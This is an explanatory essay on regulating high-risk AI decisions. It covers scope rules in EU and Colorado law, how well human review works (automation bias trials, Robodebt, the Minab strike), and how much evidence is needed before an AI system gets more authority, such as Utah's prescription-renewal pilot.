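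The EU AI Act and Colorado's new AI law are more alike than this debate suggests. The AI Act gives duties to deployers as well as providers, and its exemption also depends on whether a system materially influences decisions. Colorado's 2024 law already covered only systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them, although the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) contrasts the new law with treating every AI-related business tool as high-risk. The larger change was that Colorado dropped duties such as impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

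The case for requirements on the system is therefore strongest for ranking and filtering, where people seldom learn what happened to them. Explanation and review are more useful after an outright rejection, because the person knows there is a decision to contest.

Covering too many systems is costly. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports technology industry fears that the 2024 law would drive companies out of the state. Suppose compliance costs $100,000 per tool. If the rules prevent a serious harm from one in five covered tools, each prevented harm costs $500,000. If lawmakers widen the category until the rules prevent a serious harm from only one tool in 50, that cost rises to $5 million. Some providers may also withdraw useful tools, leaving employers to rely on human judgments that could be worse.

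The Commission's draft classifies online marketplaces as high-risk if they rank self-employed service providers for customers, because the rankings affect people's livelihoods. A small site for finding plumbers could then face the same duties as a national recruitment system.

When a law covers too few systems, the harm is harder to see. Colorado's new law excludes many activities related to fraud prevention, so someone who loses access to a bank account because of a mistaken fraud alert may have no right under it to an explanation. Lawmakers probably hear more about unnecessary duties, because companies can calculate what those duties cost them, while people screened out by an exempt system may never know it happened.

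### Agents with no fixed purpose

Rules based on intended purpose are hard to apply to a general agent that takes on whatever its user asks. Suppose a company tells its office agent to fill six interview slots from 60 applications. Scheduling interviews is an administrative task that can be exempt under the Commission's draft, but the agent must first choose which six applicants to interview, and that choice is a high-risk judgment.

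The draft puts much of the responsibility on the agent's provider. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote such uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring general chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules.

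A provider might respond by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials. The ten-person company could then become responsible, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties. A company that rents a model can't document the model's training data or redesign the model. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, and it is not yet clear whether one careless request would count as changing the purpose.

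Written exclusions alone could therefore shift responsibility without changing what agents do. The provider could instead enforce the exclusion by limiting the agent's permissions. For example, the scheduling agent could see calendars and a list of people the recruiter has already chosen, but not the applications. The agent would then have to ask whom to invite.

Colorado's law excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision and its usage policy prohibits such use. If the ten-person company meant the agent to choose whom to interview, the exclusion probably would not apply. The company would then have to notify all 60 applicants and give an explanation to the 54 who did not get interviews. It may not realize this, because it asked only for a schedule.

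## Human review of high-risk judgments

Rules for high-risk judgments usually rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. European law will require employers and agencies to assign someone to oversee the system, and Colorado's law lets people ask for a human review after an adverse decision. Whether either protects people depends on what the reviewer can do.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model that reads each claimant's file and recommends whether to keep paying. A caseworker confirms or rejects each recommendation before it takes effect. The model recommends ending a man's payments because his file shows warehouse wages that belong to someone else with the same name.

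### What a reviewer needs

The caseworker can catch this mistake only if she has independent information, such as the warehouse's own records or a phone call to the claimant. If her screen shows only the file and the model's summary of it, she will see the same wages and probably reach the same conclusion. She also needs to know the benefit rules and how often records get mixed up, so that she can recognize that something is wrong.

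A reviewer with 60 recommendations to check in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 7.5 minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to confirm wages with an employer, she can do that for at most 22 claimants, which leaves almost no time for the other 38.

The reviewer needs the power to reject the model's judgment, so that her rejection keeps the payments going instead of only adding a comment to the file. Rejecting it also has to be safe for her. If she can confirm with one click but has to write a 15-minute justification to reject, or if her manager counts disagreements with the model as errors, she has good reason to confirm. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another, so even an expert with a free hour can't discover the mixed-up wages from the file alone.

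Even a well-supported reviewer can make results worse by overturning recommendations that were right. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *w* the share of right recommendations that she wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the caseworker corrects 40% of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the right recommendations. Out of 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 errors and introduces about 29. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases and she still corrects 40% of its errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns fewer than about 0.4% of the right recommendations. But some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly ending someone's payments can make them lose their home, while wrongly continuing them costs the office money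 that it may get back. If her 29 new errors all favor claimants, the office may still be right to keep her reviewing cases.

### Before, during and after a decision

The caseworker reviews each recommendation before it takes effect. Only this kind of review can prevent all the harm from a mistake, but it takes a reviewer's time on every case.

Monitoring during operation can reveal patterns across many cases that no one could see in a single file. For instance, an analyst might notice that the model ends payments twice as often for people with common surnames. By then, some of those people will have lost money. The analyst also needs the power to suspend the model to keep the pattern from continuing.

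An appeal comes after the decision, and its great advantage is that the claimant takes part. He knows he has never worked in a warehouse, even if the office's records may not show it. But many people never appeal, and those who win may win too late if their payments stop in the meantime. The office could prevent harm from the delay by continuing to pay until it decides the appeal.

### How wrong advice affects experts

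Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect in medicine.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

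| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the software's suggestion was wrong. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that checked its staff only on cases the software handled well would therefore learn little about which of them could catch a mistake.

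The product did not exist, and a hospital would be unlikely to accept anywhere near 12 errors in 40, so these percentages don't predict how radiologists perform at work. A better product would make fewer errors, but radiologists might trust it more and catch a smaller share of them.

Training people to be critical of AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM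 Clinician.

Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with partly wrong advice got only about 62% of the other three right.

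The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the effect of following bad advice from the effect of not receiving good advice. Physicians who ignored a wrong recommendation might still have scored lower than colleagues who received a correct one, and this could explain a substantial part of the gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that an earlier randomized study found no significant benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, but that benefits may be larger when physicians have had training in AI, as those in this trial had.

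*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) later tested a remedy in a randomized trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. They again worked on six cases with three deliberate errors, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, an accuracy rating for each recommendation, and a green, yellow or red light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

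The remedy probably helped, although the benefit could be small. It may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. Other models can easily disagree with a mistake a researcher inserted, but models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. If all three rating models made the same error as ChatGPT, the physician would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and might trust it more than they would have without the light.

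### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that such rules can do more harm than good. The argument is based on evidence that people can't do the job these policies give them, since they both follow bad advice and override good advice. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on a more ordinary problem, that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

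A human review rule meant to protect claimants can legitimize a flawed system, and it lets the vendor and the agency that buys the system avoid accountability for the harm. Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a model that is wrong 10% of the time. When critics object, the office answers that a caseworker will check every recommendation. If she catches a tenth of the errors, the error rate is still 9%. Without the promise of human review, the office might never have bought the model.

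Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence mostly counts against review that nobody designed or tested. When a team treats the reviewer as part of the system, it can measure how often she catches errors, change what she sees and measure again, as researchers did in the trial with traffic lights. This brings them close to Green, who also accepts oversight that is supported by evidence. They still disagree over what an agency should do before it has that evidence. Green would have the agency wait, whereas a law that only requires a reviewer lets it go ahead. Waiting is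 the better default when an error could make someone lose their home, but it also does harm if the staff now doing the work make more mistakes than the model would.

### Mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is the best example of a tested arrangement for human review. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with a process supported by AI software. The software first assigned each scan to one or two radiologists, so a radiologist still read every scan, and it also helped them look for cancers.

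According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so AI improved detection without increasing the rate of false alarms.

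The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and include some that the screening missed. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. From those counts, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers met their goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than a margin they chose in advance, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

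The detection figures, together with the interval cancers, imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a much smaller difference than expected if all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, or that would never have harmed the woman. Finding these raises the detection rate without necessarily helping anyone. However, epocrates reports that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, which suggests that some of the earlier detections mattered.

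The saving in radiologists' work is clearer. Interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a cancer news service. If workload means the number of readings, and every scan previously had two, then about 88% of scans had only one. The 44% does not translate exactly into hours, because difficult scans take longer to read.

These radiologists seem to have done much better than those in the Dratsch experiment, and the software's quality probably explains much of the difference. These radiologists also had the scan itself as independent evidence. The trial also accounted for software mistakes that the radiologists did not catch. If the software wrongly sent a scan to only one radiologist, who then missed a cancer, that cancer counted against the AI group once it appeared.

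Few fields other than screening can run this kind of test. A woman's later diagnosis shows what the screening missed, usually within two years. But an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a benefits office may never hear from someone whose payments it wrongly ended.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people affected by an automated judgment had to check it themselves. Starting in 2015, the government used an automated system to find welfare recipients it believed had been overpaid and to demand the money back. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

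The system used a simple rule, not a learned model. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes how it averaged a person's annual income over fortnights and compared the result with their benefit payments. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income while on them. The rule spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The arithmetic was correct, but the method could only give the right answer for people with a steady income.

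Once the system had produced a debt, the recipient had to disprove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. Its letters did not explain why or how the debt had arisen, and during some periods they gave no phone number. People often could not resolve the matter in person.

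Automation also put more people in this position. Information Age reports that the scheme made as many interventions in a week as the department had previously made in a year.

The scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government took almost three more years to stop the main practice that caused the harm. In November 2019, it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. According to *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia in a later government of the opposing party, the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and ended in 2020 after the Federal Court had found it unlawful.

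A clerk with payslips, time to read them and the power to cancel a debt could have prevented many of the false debts, but one who saw only the annual income and the averaging rule would have calculated the same debts more slowly. The report's key message, according to the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM, was "There should have been a human in the loop," which is therefore only partly right. Individual appeals also had a limited effect, because winning one canceled a single debt and left the rule in place. The Federal Court's finding mattered more because it concerned the legality of the scheme.

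The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address these weaknesses. It said agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. An outside body should have the power to audit automated decisions. Senior officials should hear about tribunal cases that raise significant legal problems, so that one person's appeal can lead to a correction for everyone affected. Agencies should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

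### Eighty-six seconds per target

Mistakes in military targeting can kill people, and the pressure to act quickly is strong. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every strike, and it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate in a given case. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it offers less guidance on software that recommends targets to people.

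Palantir's Maven Smart System is software of the latter kind. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan strikes on them. The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 US targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

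These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can review targets at once:

Average review time = time between strikes × number of teams working at once

At one strike every 86 seconds, ten teams would have about 14 minutes for each target, and 50 teams would have about 72. Much of the work also happened before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a target list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize, and says reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The pace is still concerning because it leaves less time for checks that take longer than expected. But even reviewers with plenty of time will approve a bad target if all their information comes from the same outdated record.

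### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156, and other totals exceed 165.

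The school building was once part of a neighboring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it gained a sports field and brightly painted walls visible in satellite images. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it as part of the base. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that officers used this outdated data to set the coordinates.

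Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the label. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the human analysts who maintained the target list. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) described CNN's reporting that officials, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting software displayed alerts. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets.

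Bloomberg's October account, summarized by EconoTimes, described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg's sources said the software used the mistaken label and recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Analysts may have left a wrong label in place, Maven may have repeated it, and officers may have accepted it because it came from Maven. Just Security warns that software can give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence" this way. The accounts differ mainly on how much each step mattered, and anonymous military sources may have reasons to blame either Maven or their colleagues.

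The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public record doesn't establish whether officers would have struck the site without Maven's recommendation, whether anyone compared old and new satellite images, how long the final review took, or whether anyone reassessed the target before the second and third missiles hit. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the review was adequate, because a person can make the final decision with the wrong information and no time to check it.

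Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because software can compare satellite images, and even an internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The argument is fair for a program that looks for reasons not to strike, because it would give reviewers independent information that a program recommending targets from an existing label does not. A naval base does not move, so the military could have run such a check well before the war without slowing the campaign.

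### Who takes the blame

When an automated system does harm, investigators often start with the person who approved its output. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

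The caseworker who stops the wrong man's payments could easily end up in this position. Her name is on the decision, and the log shows that she had the option to reject it, but probably not that she had 60 cases that day and no access to the warehouse's records.

Something similar could happen over Minab. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that prosecutors would have to prove intent, and that a mistake based on old data would not qualify. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic, but that charge applies only to uniformed service members and requires evidence of an individual's failure. It would be fair against an officer who had current images and enough time to check them but did not look. But if CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are right, the people who overrode the warnings and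 cut the civilian-harm staff had more influence over the outcome than whoever approved this one target.

Some reviewers have what they need and still approve without looking, so a poor system should not excuse every reviewer. Responsibility should follow control, which means the manager who sets the caseload should answer for a lack of time, and the agency that designs the screen should answer for what it leaves out. To assign responsibility this way, the benefits office would have to log how long the caseworker had, what information she could see and what happened the last few times she refused.

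## Evidence needed before a system gets more authority

Suppose the benefits office wants its model to end payments without the caseworker's review. She misses some of the model's mistakes, but without her nobody would catch any before the money stopped. The office therefore needs evidence of how the model performs on its own, and how much evidence depends on how badly a mistake would harm a claimant.

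Engineers who build reactors and railway signals have long required more reliability where a failure can do more harm. The expected-loss formula leads to the same rule. If the refund shop makes 1,000 unchecked payments a month and will accept $100 in unrecoverable losses, its agent can be wrong 0.25% of the time when an error costs $40, but only 0.002% of the time when an error costs $5,000. AI developers have begun to describe their requirements this way too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see." Older engineering standards express this relationship in numbers.

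### Grading the reliability a system needs

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how dangerous the plant would be without the equipment and how much the equipment must reduce that danger. The required reduction determines which of four safety integrity levels the equipment must meet. Each level limits the chance of failure when needed for equipment that acts once a year or less, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for equipment in constant use.

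| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. A software bug is present from the start, so for software the standard mainly requires stricter methods of specification, design and testing at each higher level.

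ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, grades each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone (severity, 1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure, 1 to 4), and how hard it is for the driver to avoid the harm (controllability, 1 to 3). In effect, engineers add the three scores. A total of 10 requires level D, the strictest, while 9, 8 and 7 require levels C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

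Suppose a lane-keeping feature sometimes steers toward oncoming traffic, a fault with severity 3 and exposure 4. If the steering force is so weak that almost any driver can overcome it, controllability is 1 and the feature needs level B. If nobody is at the wheel, controllability is 3 and the same fault requires level D. Similarly, a system that gains authority because its owner has removed the human needs better evidence than before, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

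### How many clean trials it takes

The 3/*n* rule, which gave the number of error-free refunds a shop would need, comes from the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set aside any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which for small *p* gives:

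*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A run of 10,000 is not enough, because a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 37% chance of completing that run without a failure. If one failure occurs in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7 / *n*, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

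By this rule, 30 failure-free trials would support the weakest requirement in the table's middle column, and 30,000 would support the strictest. Systems in constant use are much harder to test. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for one device. Engineers therefore calculate such rates from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups.

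The rule also requires that the trials resemble real use, that someone can recognize a failure, and that the system stays the same throughout.

### What driving has shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they were safe. Crashes were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company's cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

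Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since covered much of the first distance. It reports 127 million miles with no human driver through September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities.

That is strong evidence on serious injuries, but much weaker evidence on deaths, which are rarer. At the 2016 human rate, 127 million miles would produce only 1.4 deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. It is reasonable to infer from how crashes work that a car that causes far fewer serious injuries also kills fewer people, but the mileage doesn't prove it.

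Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself, and the result depends on the human benchmark chosen. The company also revised its software many times, so the miles cover several versions of the system. Still, few other AI systems with authority to act have evidence nearly as good. Crashes are hard to miss, police and insurers record them independently, and human drivers provide a baseline. The benefits office has no comparable record of the people whose payments it wrongly ended.

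### Bounding a part that nobody can fully verify

The pressure controller has a complete specification, which is to close the valve above a certain pressure. Nobody can write one for recognizing a pedestrian or deciding whether a claimant is still eligible, so developers train a model on examples instead. Engineers then have no complete specification to check the model against, and they can't test every input. The inputs also change over time as streets, fraud schemes and benefit rules change. A developer may replace the model every few months, and each replacement makes old test results weaker evidence about the current system.

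Engineers can demand less of a learned component by pairing it with a simpler one that they can specify and verify. The learned component proposes an action, and the simpler one checks that action against a fixed safe range just before it takes effect, substituting a safe action if the proposal is outside the range. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind for its pilot, whose behavior also can't be fully specified. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes the controls, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

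For a car, the check could be the stopping distance:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A car traveling at 15 meters per second (about 34 miles per hour) needs about 26 meters to stop, assuming half a second to react and braking of 6 meters per second squared. A simple controller can brake whenever an obstacle is closer than that, regardless of what the learned planner outputs.

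This arrangement greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 trips, and the checker lets through one dangerous proposal in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action takes effect once in 10 million trips. Testing the whole car to show this would take 30 million trips without a dangerous action, but testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 trials for the planner and 30,000 for the checker.

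A checker doesn't reduce the evidence needed if it relies on the same camera as the system it checks, because both fail when the camera misses a pedestrian. It also needs a limit it can calculate. Software can easily ensure that a repeat prescription is for a listed drug, at the old dose, for no more than 90 days, but it can't tell whether the patient's new cough is a side effect.

### Utah's prescription renewals

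Utah is testing how far an AI system can take on a decision the state normally reserves for licensed clinicians: whether to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In January 2026, a system built by Doctronic began handling patients' renewal requests. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company for 12 months. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although the state published it as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It grants authority in three phases.

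| Phase | Who releases a renewal to the pharmacy | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician | Every AI decision, in advance |
| 2 | The AI system | Every AI decision for the next 1,000 patients, afterward |
| 3 | The AI system | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group in Utah's AI prescription renewal program now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. The signed contract originally set the threshold at 250 patients in total, but Utah later changed it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which did not match the contract then but is correct now.

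The change matters because the drugs on the list carry very different risks. They range from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that help prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Under the old rule, 250 successful renewals of vitamins and allergy pills could have led to the system getting more authority over blood thinners. Grouping the drugs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the groups follow the nine classes in the contract's drug list, aspirin is in the same group as apixaban, and a record made up mostly of aspirin renewals would provide little evidence about how safely the system handles apixaban, the riskier drug.

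Even if the AI system handles 250 cases in a group without an error, its error rate for that group could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, it would get about 120 of every 10,000 prescription renewals wrong. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases without an error.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and that at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

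The 97% figure comes from a method that favors the AI system. A second opinion could overturn the first physician's objection to a renewal, but as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, renewals that the first physician accepted were not reviewed again. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing.

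A disagreement between a reviewer and the AI system doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident at about three months, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements as worse than minor to moderate risk. The system also erred toward caution. It referred 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary.

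The contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no passing score. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter with Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot, and requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have failed the first test, although the two companies may count disagreements differently. A company could pass that test with four disagreements in 250 cases, but this result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, which is above the 2% limit.

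### What else protects the patients

Since 250 cases can't establish that the AI system is safe on its own, safety has to depend mostly on other safeguards. Several are simple limits that a checker can enforce. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it can renew a prescription for at most 90 days. It checks the patient's identity and looks up the latest prescription in a national database. If the records conflict, it has to pass the case to a physician.

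Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a physician. Patients also need to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, so an error shouldn't repeat for years.

The sampling in phase 3 may be the weakest point. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and gets ten wrong. If physicians review a random 5%, they will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Sampling can estimate an error rate over many months, but it gives individual patients almost no protection. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous."

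Physicians had already objected to the pilot's first phase. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The response addressed the immediate concern but did not establish what evidence would justify phase 2. The American College of Physicians argued that renewals are often more complex than they look, since a physician may have to consider new symptoms, lab results and other illnesses.

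In response to some of the criticism, Utah began an independent evaluation, set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. In May, the state examined whether to require access to patients' health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). It later told the board that it had improved the requirements on records. Patients' existing records would give reviewers information that doesn't come from the AI system.

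After seven months, the pilot was still in phase 1, which suggests that officials did not treat the advance as automatic. But they did not wait for its outcome before approving others. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah had approved three more pilots that could end with AI systems providing care plans and medication without human review. These pilots will test the office's statement that "the evidence we require rises with the risk."

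### Making the argument explicit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. For Doctronic's renewals of blood thinner prescriptions, the main claim might be that AI renewals harm no more patients than physicians' renewals do. That would depend on at least two smaller claims, that the system collects the relevant facts and that it draws the right conclusion from them.

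The agreement rates in the Utah data support the second claim but can hardly support the first, because the physicians worked from facts the system had collected. Evidence for the first claim would have to come from another source, such as a comparison with patients' full records or a second interview by a nurse.

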